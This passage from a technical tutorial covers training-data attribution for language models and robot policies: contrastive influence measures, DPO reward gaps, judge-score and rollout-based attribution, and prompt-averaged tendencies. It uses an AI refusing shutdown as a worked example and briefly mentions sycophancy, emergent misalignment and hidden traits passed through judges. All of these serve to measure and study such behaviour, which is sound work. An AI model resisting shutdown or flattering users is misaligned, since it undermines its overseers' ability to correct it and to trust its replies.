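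A minimal edit changes only the property under study, such as one name or one grammatical ending. It best cancels what the two outputs share, but it works only for properties that a small edit can change. For a faulty summary or description, a person can correct only the errors in the model's output. The corrected version is a better counterpart than an independently written reference, which would also differ in phrasing.

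Refusal and compliance are harder to match, because a typical refusal apologises and explains while a typical compliant reply starts on the task. For the shutdown prompt, an analyst could write a closely matched pair, "I do not consent to being shut down" and "I do consent to being shut down", but the model may rarely write either sentence.

For a single prompt, comparing an output with everything else the model could have written ranks documents the same way as measuring the output alone. For example, if the model refuses with probability P, the contrast between refusing and not refusing is the log-odds, log P − log(1 − P), which gives the same ranking as log P. A contrast changes the ranking only when it compares the output with a narrower set of alternatives.

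### Tracing errors in summaries and descriptions

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used contrasts to find the training examples behind a model's mistakes. The usual approach is to find examples that raise the probability of the wrong output and delete them. But in text generation, as in the earlier three-class example, lowering the probability of the wrong output need not raise that of the right one, because the probability can go to many other outputs.

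Suppose a summariser gives the wrong country, China, a probability of 0.5 and the right one, England, 0.3. Deleting some training examples might change these to 0.35 and 0.2. The error has become less likely, but the difference between its log-probability and that of the correct answer has grown from 0.51 to 0.56.

Ladhak and colleagues therefore measured the log-probability of the error minus that of its correction. They estimated influence on this contrast in an unusual way:

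1. Take a few gradient steps from the trained model towards the corrected outputs, and save the result.
2. Start again from the same model and take the same number of steps towards the erroneous outputs.
3. Score each training example by its loss under the first model minus its loss under the second.
4. Train a classifier to separate the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the whole dataset.

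For small steps, the score in step 3 is proportional to the gradient dot product between the training example and the contrast. A high score means the example favours the error over the correction. The method is faster than TracIn because it needs only the loss on each training example, not the gradient.

To test it, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a dataset of news summaries. Where an article and its summary both mentioned England, for example, they changed the name in the summary to China half the time. They did the same for three other pairs of places, planting between 722 and 2,383 errors per pair. They then took five faulty summaries per pair from the trained model and restored the original name to make the counterparts.

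The method reached a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 would mean that every planted error ranked above every other example. BM25 reached 0.13 and TracIn 0.03. On the London–Belfast swap, the full method scored 0.96. Removing the classifier lowered the score only to 0.86, but removing the contrast lowered it to 0.18. Adding both to TracIn raised its score from 0.02 to 0.87, so the gain does not depend on the method's unusual way of estimating influence.

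Planted swaps are nearly ideal for a contrast, because the counterpart differs from the error only in the name that was changed in the training data. Retraining on two real datasets was a harder test. One contained New York Times articles, and the errors were people's names that did not appear in the article. In the other, E2E, a model turns structured facts about restaurants into sentences and sometimes adds or omits a fact. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 outputs for the New York Times dataset and five for E2E.

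| Training examples removed | Summaries with an invented name | Semantic error rate on E2E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05% | 6.08 |
| Chosen by TracIn | 17.86% | 5.08 |
| Chosen by Contrastive Error Attribution | 5.24% | 2.76 |
| Chosen by rules that detect the errors directly | 7.14% | 1.43 |

These are reductions of about 70% and 55%. For the news summaries, the two attribution methods each removed 50,000 examples, while the rules removed 23,000. With 20,000 removals, the contrastive method reduced the errors by 34%. Its 50,000 removals also slightly lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, from 44.5 to 42.5.

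Ladhak and colleagues did not retrain with the contrast left out, so their retraining results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the contrast contributes. The classifier also learns what faulty examples look like in general, so it may select some that had little influence on the corrected outputs.

### When the correct sentence is enough

Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings with and without the contrast. For four grammatical patterns, they trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences containing one pattern. They kept the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

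| Example of a pair | Share of the top ten with the pattern, using the contrast and K-FAC | Did the correct sentence alone do about as well? |
|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Yes |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50% | Yes |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% | No |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | No |

K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. The third row covers negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a question. For these and for reflexives, the contrast found many more relevant sentences than either member of the pair did alone. One likely reason is that training sentences about boys or injuries can also make "The boy hurt himself" more probable, and these effects largely cancel in the contrast.

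The reflexive result is weaker than it looks, because finding sentences that contain "himself" is easier than finding the sentences from which the model learned when to use it. Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as relevant, and in the largest model 96% of the relevant sentences found by K-FAC repeated the query's own pronoun. BM25 scored 100% on the same contrast, since "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ.

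For facts, measuring the correct statement alone again gave much the same ranking as measuring the contrast. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. The contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" does not remove sentences that name only one entity, because a sentence that mentions only France can still make "France" more likely than "Germany".

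An analyst who wants evidence specific to Paris could subtract the same France–Germany contrast measured on a prompt about Oslo. This would cancel a general preference for "France", though Sindlinger and colleagues did not try it. They rescaled each gradient to unit length before subtracting one from the other, so their contrasts may retain some of what the two sentences share.

### Combining many pairs with a logistic loss

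A single pair rarely represents a whole grammatical rule. The natural summary is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. But accuracy stays constant until a pair flips and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, replaced it with a logistic loss on the contrast m of each pair, which they call the margin:

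L_pair = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

∇L_pair = −σ(−m) ∇m

The factor σ(−m) weights each pair. It is 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0, 0.018 for a pair the model gets right with a margin of 4, and 0.88 for a pair it gets wrong with a margin of −2, so the last pair counts about 49 times as much as the second. For a single pair, the weight is constant, so the loss ranks documents the same way as the plain contrast, apart from the sign.

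Measuring the logistic loss across many pairs mainly identifies training data that affects the model's weak or mistaken preferences. As with a sum of log-probabilities, what the model has already learned well counts for very little. An average of the plain margins would be better for finding the training data behind those well-learned preferences.

Dai and colleagues tested the measure by retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using 307 to 462 pairs for each. After setting aside sentences that directly showed a phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They compared this with removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

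The extra drop in accuracy on unused pairs ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across the phenomena, with a median of about 12, and it appeared in all five models. Keyword matching with BM25 was much less effective. For reflexives separated from their subject by a relative clause, accuracy was 62% after removing random sentences, 61% after removing those BM25 selected, and 34% after removing the influential sentences.

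The damage was also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original models, and on the others by 0.3. We would expect this if the contrast had cancelled general effects on fluency. But Dai and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the correct sentences alone, so it does not show that the contrast was necessary.

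Some of the largest drops in accuracy occurred where the models had barely learned the rule. For "ever" in questions, as in "Should I ever join?", accuracy fell from 31%, already below the 50% expected from guessing, to 4%. Dai and colleagues caution that such drops may reflect preferences tied to the test's sentence templates rather than lost grammatical knowledge.

### Preference pairs and implicit reward

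Datasets for training assistants often contain ready-made pairs to compare, with a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), for example, the preferred reply says that a required tool is missing, or uses the right tool when one is available. The preference can also come from a scoring function, such as the one *Learning How to Cube* (2026) uses to rank two ways of splitting up a logic problem.

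Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on such pairs while comparing it with a frozen copy, the reference model. It implies a reward for each reply, which *FocalPO* (2025) gives as

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here β is a positive constant and Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two replies to the same prompt:

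r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β [(log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)) − (log p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p_ref(y⁻ | x))]

The reference model is frozen, so its term has no gradient. A fine-tuning example's influence on this reward gap is therefore β times its influence on the plain contrast, and both quantities give the same ranking of examples.

The contrast and the reward gap have different values, though. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a contrast of 4 on each of two pairs, the reference model has contrasts of 4 and −4, and β is 0.1. The reward gaps are then 0 and 0.8, so fine-tuning changed only the second preference. An analyst who wants to trace the reward gap to pretraining data can't treat the reference model as fixed, because different pretraining data would have changed it too.

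The DPO loss is the logistic loss above with the reward gap in place of the margin. The reference model affects its gradient only through the weight on each pair, as the formula in *The Reasoning Trap* shows. A small β makes the weights much more equal across pairs. If the contrast is 4, the reference contrast is 3 and β is 0.1, the weight is σ(−0.1) = 0.48, compared with 0.018 under Dai and colleagues' loss. Summing DPO losses can therefore give a different ranking from summing Dai and colleagues' losses on the same data.

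When the training examples are themselves preference pairs, the training gradient is also a contrast between two replies. A pair's score then splits exactly into the effect of promoting the preferred reply and the effect of suppressing the rejected one.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the reward gap to select training pairs. The gap describes how the current model scores a pair, but a pair with a large gradient may still have no effect on the behaviour of interest. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model and the training set-up as well as the pair itself.

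Influence scores have helped find bad preference labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which learns to score replies from human preferences. The researchers flipped some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic replies, and influence scores detected the flipped labels better than every baseline.

### Contrasting two unpaired sets

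Some behaviours have many examples but no matched pairs. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first looked for the sources of toxic language by averaging the log-probability of many toxic completions. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of training examples and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Many of the top documents scored highly because of common tokens, such as punctuation and "the".

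They therefore subtracted the average for non-toxic completions:

φ = mean of log p over toxic completions − mean of log p over non-toxic completions

The completions came from RealToxicityPrompts, with about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic examples. Because the two sets have different prompts, the subtraction removes only what they share on average. If the toxic examples are more often about politics, for instance, documents about politics will still score highly.

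Coalson and colleagues split this differential score by training token, selected about 2% of the tokens, and trained new models with a penalty for predicting them. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell from 51% to 46%.

Much of the improvement came from other parts of the method. Selecting only the tokens with the highest differential scores worked poorly, so Coalson and colleagues also ranked whole documents and included neighbouring tokens. In a 410-million-parameter model, ignoring the selected tokens during training lowered the average worst-case toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.30, and penalising them lowered it to 0.14. No experiment removed only the subtraction, so its contribution is unknown.

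### How contrasts go wrong

When two outputs differ in length, subtracting their summed log-probabilities doesn't fully remove a document's effect on general fluency. Suppose a refusal has 60 tokens, a consenting reply has four, and a document raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. The difference is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, even though the document favours neither decision.

Dividing by length removes this effect but gives each token in a short reply more weight than each token in a long one. Raising one decisive token's log-probability by 1 adds 1/60 to the refusal's average but 1/4 to the consent's. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar problem even in near-identical sentences, because their tokenizer splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. Writing replies of equal length, or measuring only the words that express the decision, avoids most of the problem.

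A counterpart can also differ in more ways than the analyst intended. One standard test of negative polarity items compares "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has rarely seen "ever" will assign the first sentence a higher probability even if it has learned nothing about where "ever" belongs.

Sindlinger and colleagues saw this happen when removing sentences with negative polarity items from a 130-million-token training set raised accuracy on the full set of such tests from 47% to 63%. They switched to pairs that keep the item and change its surroundings. A simple check before computing any influence is to list every difference between the two outputs, including word frequency and number of tokens.

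The contrast can also be large between outputs that the model almost never produces. For two completions with probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred million, the contrast is 4.6, the same as for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005. The analyst should therefore report both probabilities.

A story or a piece of open-ended advice may have no natural counterpart. Taking the difference with any alternative text then also subtracts the effects of that text's own peculiarities. One option is to write several counterparts that differ from the output in unrelated ways and keep the documents that score highly against all of them. If no reasonable counterpart exists, the output's log-probability alone is easier to interpret.

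## Measuring accuracy, judge scores and rewards

Developers usually care less about log-probabilities than about how many questions a model answers correctly, what grades a judge (a second model following written instructions) gives its replies, or how often a robot completes its task. These numbers can't be used directly in the influence formula, because it requires ∇φ and they have no usable gradient.

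Accuracy on one question is a step function, as it was for the grammatical pairs. In the toy model of Paris, Lyon and Rome, accuracy stays at exactly 1 as long as "Paris" has the highest logit, so every training document gets a score of zero.

When a judge grades a model's output, the gradient can't flow back through the sampling step, because the grade depends only on the sampled text. A small change to the model's parameters alters how often the model writes each text, but not the grade of any given text.

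Researchers can avoid the problem by replacing the metric with a differentiable surrogate, averaging the metric over sampled outputs, or using a method that requires only the metric's values.

### Using the loss as a surrogate

The simplest proxy for accuracy is the loss on correct answers. Ruis and colleagues knew of no evidence that training data that influences the loss also influences the accuracy of generated text, so they tested this by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset with short free-form answers, and separately on 10,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice dataset.

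For each dataset, they computed the training examples' influence on 50 validation questions, using EK-FAC and a version of TracIn that amounts to a gradient dot product at the final checkpoint. They removed the most helpful examples, fine-tuned the original model again with five random seeds, and measured accuracy on the same 50 questions.

| Examples removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, TracIn | Accuracy, EK-FAC |
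|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE, 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy more than removing random ones at every removal size, so the loss was a workable proxy for accuracy here. The evidence that EK-FAC beats TracIn on accuracy is weaker, because a difference of five percentage points on 50 questions is two or three answers, and results varied considerably between seeds.

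The difference between EK-FAC and TracIn was clearer when Ruis and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a fine-tuned GPT-2. Removing the 300 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest raised perplexity by 0.90 more than removing random examples did, while removing TracIn's top 300 raised it by 0.30 more. They suggest that curvature mattered less in the accuracy tests because those models trained for only one epoch.

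Ruis and colleagues also warn that nobody knows in advance how many examples must be removed to change an answer. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example, but removing thousands can have joint effects that the estimate misses. A retraining test that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the influence scores were wrong.

The surrogate also has to use correct answers. In their main study, Ruis and colleagues measured the log-probability of the model's own completions, and half of its completions for factual questions were wrong. A document that makes a wrong completion more likely would probably lower accuracy.

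### A surrogate for robot success

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar surrogate for robots that learn by imitation. A policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) trains to copy human or scripted demonstrations. The aim is to pick, from a large, mixed collection, the demonstrations that most improve success on a new task. Measuring success directly requires rollouts, in which the robot attempts the task, and success has no gradient. *DataMIL* therefore measures the policy's imitation loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the new task.

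They compared this surrogate with the real metric on a simulated task of moving an object past a wall. One datamodel predicted success rates from actual rollouts, and another predicted the held-out loss. They used each datamodel to select the top 10% of the training data, then trained a new policy on each selection. Using the loss instead of rollouts reduced the final success rate only slightly, and the same pattern held on three other simulated tasks.

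Across 50 simulated tasks, *DataMIL* improved average success by 10% over the best method that selects data by similarity. The advantage was small on ten longer tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 100 tasks, where *DataMIL* averaged 37.8% success, compared with 36.4% for the best alternative, and ranked first on only two tasks. On real robots, it averaged 61% across four experiments, compared with 40% for the best alternative, although each experiment had only 14 to 39 trials and one training seed.

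An unweighted loss counts a robot's error in empty space as much as one that makes it drop an object. Dass and colleagues improved the surrogate by doubling the weight of the moments just before the robot grasps the object. Similarly, an analyst can score a language model only on the tokens that determine whether its answer is correct.

### Averaging the score over sampled outputs

Although the score of a single text has no gradient, the average score over everything the model might write does. Let r(y) be the score of output y. The expected score is

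J = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y)

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The last expression is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the score r(y) times the gradient of the log-probability, ∇log p(y | x). An analyst can estimate it by sampling N outputs, scoring each one and averaging the products. The estimate uses only the scores' values, so the scores can come from a judge, a person or a program that runs code the model wrote. This estimator is called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. The earlier method for measuring content is the special case where r is 1 for texts that express the content and 0 for all others.

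Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

and b times zero is zero. In a small sample, however, the gradients of the log-probabilities rarely average to exactly zero. Without a baseline, the estimate then contains a large random component that depends on which texts the model happened to write.

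Suppose that a judge gives four sampled replies scores of 90, 70, 20 and 20. Their mean is 50, and subtracting it leaves weights of +40, +20, −30 and −30. Three training documents might have the following influence on each reply's log-probability:

| Training document | Reply scored 90 | Reply scored 70 | First reply scored 20 | Second reply scored 20 | Influence without baseline | Influence with baseline |
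|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the same general style | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Careful worked answers | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Careless forum answers | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 1.25 | −6.25 |

For the careful answers, the last column is (40 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1) / 4 = 6.5. Without the baseline, the document in the same general style ranks first because it makes all four replies, good and bad, more likely. The careless answers also get a positive score, even though they mainly support the two bad replies.

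Each reply's own score contributes to the mean, which shrinks the estimate by a factor of (N − 1)/N on average. Dividing by three instead of four corrects this. The correction can't change a ranking within one prompt, but it matters when an analyst combines prompts with different numbers of samples.

### CUPID: tracing a robot's success to its demonstrations

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robot imitation learning. It defines a demonstration's performance influence as the change in the policy's expected return when the demonstration gets slightly more weight in training. The return is +1 if a rollout succeeds and −1 if it fails.

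The expected return depends on how the world responds to the robot's actions, which nobody can differentiate. But the probability of a rollout is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on its parameters:

∇log p(rollout) = Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′)

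Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in state s′, and the sum covers every step of the rollout. Substituting this into the score-function gradient and then into the influence formula gives their main proposition. For demonstrations of T steps,

I_J(demonstration) = average over rollouts of (R / T) Σ Σ I_action

I_action is the influence of one step in the demonstration on the log-probability of one action in the rollout. The double sum covers all pairs of demonstration and rollout steps. A demonstration scores well if it makes the actions taken in successful rollouts more likely, and badly if it does so for the actions taken in failed ones. The same formula works for a language model if the actions are tokens and the return is a judge's score.

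The proposition is exact under the same assumptions as the influence formula, but large networks violate them. The scores that Agia and colleagues compute are also approximate, because they use TRAK to approximate the action influences and replace log π with the squared size of the network's output. They make this replacement because their policies are diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise and have no easily computed log-probability.

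Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts per policy in simulation and 25 on real robots. The selected data stopped changing much after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on a harder task with two robot arms. They point out that selecting data requires only a rough ordering of helpful and harmful demonstrations, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each effect precisely.

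In simulation, policies trained on *CUPID*'s selections matched or outperformed those trained on data chosen for its quality, even though people rated the quality-based selections more highly. A version of *CUPID* that also used a quality score did best. On the two-armed task, it outperformed a published policy using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On a task of medium difficulty, however, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

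The real-robot tests show why outcomes can matter more than apparent quality:

| Task | What was wrong with the data | Success before | Success after *CUPID* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucking a box under a shelf | Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the box, which stopped working when its weight distribution changed | 0% | 84–88% |
| Taking a book from a shelf | A white background usually appeared with a horizontal pull, which drops any book stacked on top | 44% | 84% |

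On a third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, selection raised the success rate by 38% on average. With 25 trials per policy, a success rate of 84% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the large improvements in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

Loss-based surrogates could also mislead in the box task. Quality-based selection favoured the sliding demonstrations, which look smooth and consistent. A held-out loss would favour them too if the held-out demonstrations also slid the box. Only rollouts with the changed box could reveal the problem.

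*CUPID* attributes the behaviour of a policy trained on a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating its own training data. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method for this setting that can measure either the log-probability of one action or an estimate of expected return. The method counts only each training record's effect on the current round's update, so it misses any effect on the data that later policies collect.

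### Methods that need only the metric's values

A datamodel needs only one recorded number for each retrained model, so it can predict accuracy, an average grade or a success rate directly. The rollout-based datamodel that Dass and colleagues used for comparison works this way.

Most of the compute goes into training the models. Dass and colleagues used 10,000 small policies for the regression, which took about 60 to 70 GPU-hours. They could reuse the same policies for all 50 tasks because only the measurement changed from task to task. Noise in the metric increases the compute needed. If a policy succeeds half the time, a success rate based on 20 rollouts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which may hide the effect of any one group of demonstrations.

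Randomness in training also adds noise. In online reinforcement learning, *RL-IF* (2026) reports an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio for the effect of removing one sample. Its retraining test instead removed 4,096 samples at a time and averaged 32 runs for each of 100 subsets.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both retraining and the gradient of φ. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameters:

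q(θ) ∝ exp(−Σ_i w_i L_i(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²)

Here L_i is the loss on training example i, w_i is its weight, and γ controls how close θ stays to the trained parameters θ*. Parameters that fit the training data well are more likely. The influence of example i is the derivative of the average φ with respect to w_i. Increasing w_i reduces the probability of parameters for which L_i is above average, and differentiating gives

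d E[φ] / dw_i = −(E[φ L_i] − E[φ] E[L_i]) = −Cov(φ, L_i)

An example therefore has positive influence if φ tends to be high when the loss on that example is low. The formula contains no derivative of φ. Suppose four nearby sets of parameters give a training example losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, while test accuracy is 80%, 78%, 70% and 72%. The sample covariance is −0.011, so the example's influence on accuracy is +0.011.

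Kreer and colleagues draw such parameters by starting from the trained model and taking noisy gradient steps while pulling the parameters back towards θ*. At each draw, they record φ and the loss on every training example of interest. If φ is differentiable and the loss has a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of the result is the usual influence formula with γ added to the Hessian's diagonal.

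In retraining tests, Bayesian influence matched EK-FAC's linear datamodeling score for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For a 14-million-parameter language model, it scored only 0.110, even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain gradient dot product. All these tests used the loss as φ. The formula also allows accuracy or a judge score, but Kreer and colleagues did not test either.

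### Comparing cost, variance and bias

| Approach | Main cost | Source of variance | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | One gradient per query | Little, because no sampling is involved | The loss and the metric may respond to different data |
| Expected score | Sampling, scoring and a gradient for each output | Too few samples, or a noisy judge | The judge's preferences |
| Datamodel of the metric | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | Randomness in training and in evaluating each model | A linear fit misses combined effects of several examples |
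| Bayesian influence | Losses on all examples, and the metric, at every draw | Too few draws | The sampler may not reach the intended distribution |

The surrogate and the expected score supply only ∇φ, so the results also contain the errors of whatever attribution method the analyst uses. Either can be the starting point for MAGIC, which differentiates through training. An average score over many prompts is still one φ and needs one backward pass, while separate scores for each prompt need many. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by estimating all the scores from a limited number of passes.

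MAGIC requires both φ and training to be smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) gives an example with an 86-million-parameter model. When the smoothing constant ε_root was zero, the influence scores were not finite. When it was 10⁻⁴ or more, the model no longer learned arithmetic. A value of 10⁻⁶ gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.96.

Bayesian influence takes the least compute when there are few training examples to score. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, because EK-FAC first had to fit its curvature matrices. But each draw requires a new pass over every training example, so with the 2,000 draws used in that comparison, scoring five million documents would take ten billion forward passes. In a conference presentation, Kreer and colleagues said the method is currently limited to about 3 billion parameters and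 50 million tokens.

Using a judge adds even more work, because estimating the average grade from ten replies at each of 2,000 draws would require 20,000 grades for a single prompt. The expected-score method could use a hundred replies from the original model instead, so it is more practical for most judge scores.

### When every sample scores alike

If all the sampled replies score 90, subtracting the mean makes every weight zero, and the analyst learns nothing about where the high score came from. If a noisy judge gives the same replies 91, 89, 90 and 90, the weights reflect only the noise. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the scores, as some reinforcement-learning methods do, would make this noise look as important as a real difference in quality.

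Rare behaviour causes the same problem. If a model does something in 1% of its replies, a hundred samples have a 37% chance of containing no example. The analyst can sample more, choose prompts where the behaviour is more common, or use a graded score that distinguishes near misses from complete failures. The analyst can also sample from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then multiply each reply's score by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate becomes unstable if this ratio is very large for a few replies.

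*CUPID*'s success on the box task is puzzling because the original policy failed in every rollout. With R = −1 throughout, the exact expected gradient is zero, and subtracting the mean return would have made every score zero. One possible explanation is that the stand-in for log π is not a log-probability, so its gradients need not average to zero. The scores may then have mainly identified demonstrations that led to the sliding motion. Removing those helped because the dataset also contained a strategy that worked.

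An analyst can easily check variation between samples by splitting the replies into two halves, computing the ranking from each, and comparing the results. Such checks are uncommon in reinforcement learning. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), no known attribution evaluation in that field had reported variation across both training seeds and sampled outputs.

### When the judge is wrong

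Influence scores explain the grades the judge gives, including its mistakes. Random mistakes add noise, which averages out over many samples. Being equally harsh on every reply has no effect, because the baseline removes it. But a preference for an irrelevant feature, such as length, does not average out.

In the example with scores of 90, 70, 20 and 20, suppose the judge adds ten points for every hundred words, and the replies have 400, 300, 100 and 100 words. Length then contributes 40, 30, 10 and 10 points. After subtracting the mean, length accounts for +17.5 of the first reply's weight of +40, and for −12.5 of each bad reply's −30. Training documents that only teach the model to write at length would appear to improve its answers. The same risk applies to studies of emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning), because researchers often use a judge to grade it.

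An analyst who knows about the bias can subtract its contribution from each score before computing the gradient. Unknown biases are harder to handle. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a model through a judge's scores, which suggests that reading the graded replies may not reveal every preference. Grading the same replies with an unrelated judge, and some of them by hand, shows whether the most influential documents depend on one judge's preferences. The analyst can reuse the gradients, so this check requires little more than the extra grades and another search.

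### When the surrogate moves and the metric does not

Loss and accuracy weight questions differently. For a one-token correct answer with probability p, the loss weights the log-odds gradient by 1 − p, which is largest for questions the model gets badly wrong. The expected accuracy is p itself, and its gradient has a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest for questions the model gets right about half the time.

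| Change in the correct answer's probability | Fall in loss | Rise in expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.9 percentage points |
| From 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 20 percentage points |
| From 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.9 percentage points |

Training data responsible for the first change would rank highest by total loss, although the model would still almost always answer that question incorrectly. If the model always gives its most probable answer, its accuracy on that question would not change.

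For short answers with a known correct form, measuring p instead of log p largely fixes this without any sampling. For longer outputs, the analyst can compare the surrogate with the real metric on existing models, such as saved checkpoints or earlier fine-tuning runs. Checkpoints from a single run can mislead, because the loss and the metric usually both improve during training. Models trained for the same time on different data are better for this comparison, because they test whether the surrogate predicts how changes in the data affect the metric.

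## Measuring a tendency across many prompts

A model that resists shutdown in one conversation may accept it in the next. Someone who says that a model is sycophantic, or that fine-tuning has made it harmful, is describing a disposition: its average behaviour over many prompts and over the different replies it could give to each. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x, and let P be a distribution over prompts. The measurement function is then

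φ = average of J(x) over prompts x from P, where J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(x, y)

J(x) is the expected score from the previous section, so the same score-function gradient applies. With m prompts and k sampled replies to each, the estimate is

∇φ ≈ (1/mk) Σ_x Σ_j (r_xj − r̄_x) ∇log p(y_xj | x)

where r_xj is the score of the j-th reply to prompt x, and r̄_x is the mean score for that prompt.

### One search for all the prompts

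The influence formula is linear in ∇φ, so averaging the prompts' gradients before the search gives the same result as averaging their scores afterwards:

−[(1/m) Σ_x ∇J(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = (1/m) Σ_x I_J(x)(z)

Attributing a tendency measured on 4,000 prompts takes only one search through the training data if the prompts' query gradients are first averaged or summed. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can do either.

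The average doesn't show which prompts a training example affects, however. Suppose that three examples have the following influence on the rate of harmful replies, and that scores across the whole training set have a spread of 6 on the first prompt and 1 on each of the others:

| Training example | Prompt about money | Prompt about illness | Prompt about AI | Average | Average after dividing by spread |
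|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A get-rich-quick post | +9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Confident, wrong advice | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A post that dismisses doctors but warns of scams | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The get-rich-quick post has the highest average but affects only one prompt. Computing separate scores for each prompt for the few hundred top-ranked examples would reveal this and take little compute, but it would miss the third example, whose two effects cancel in the average. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the full table of scores, one for each pair of training example and query.

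### How many prompts, and how many replies to each

Sampling error in an influence score has two parts. If the score varies between prompts with variance σ_b², and between replies to the same prompt with variance σ_w², the error variance is roughly

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

With σ_b² = 1, σ_w² = 9 and a budget of 440 replies, the error variance is 0.120 for ten prompts, 0.043 for 44 and 0.030 for 110. For a fixed budget, more prompts are better as long as each prompt still gets enough replies to estimate r̄_x. If the analyst cares only about a fixed list of prompts, the σ_b² term disappears.

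Averaging over more data reduces the variation due to items, prompt wording and repeated sampling, but not the effects of temperature and scoring method, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). To see those effects, the analyst has to repeat the measurement with a second judge or temperature.

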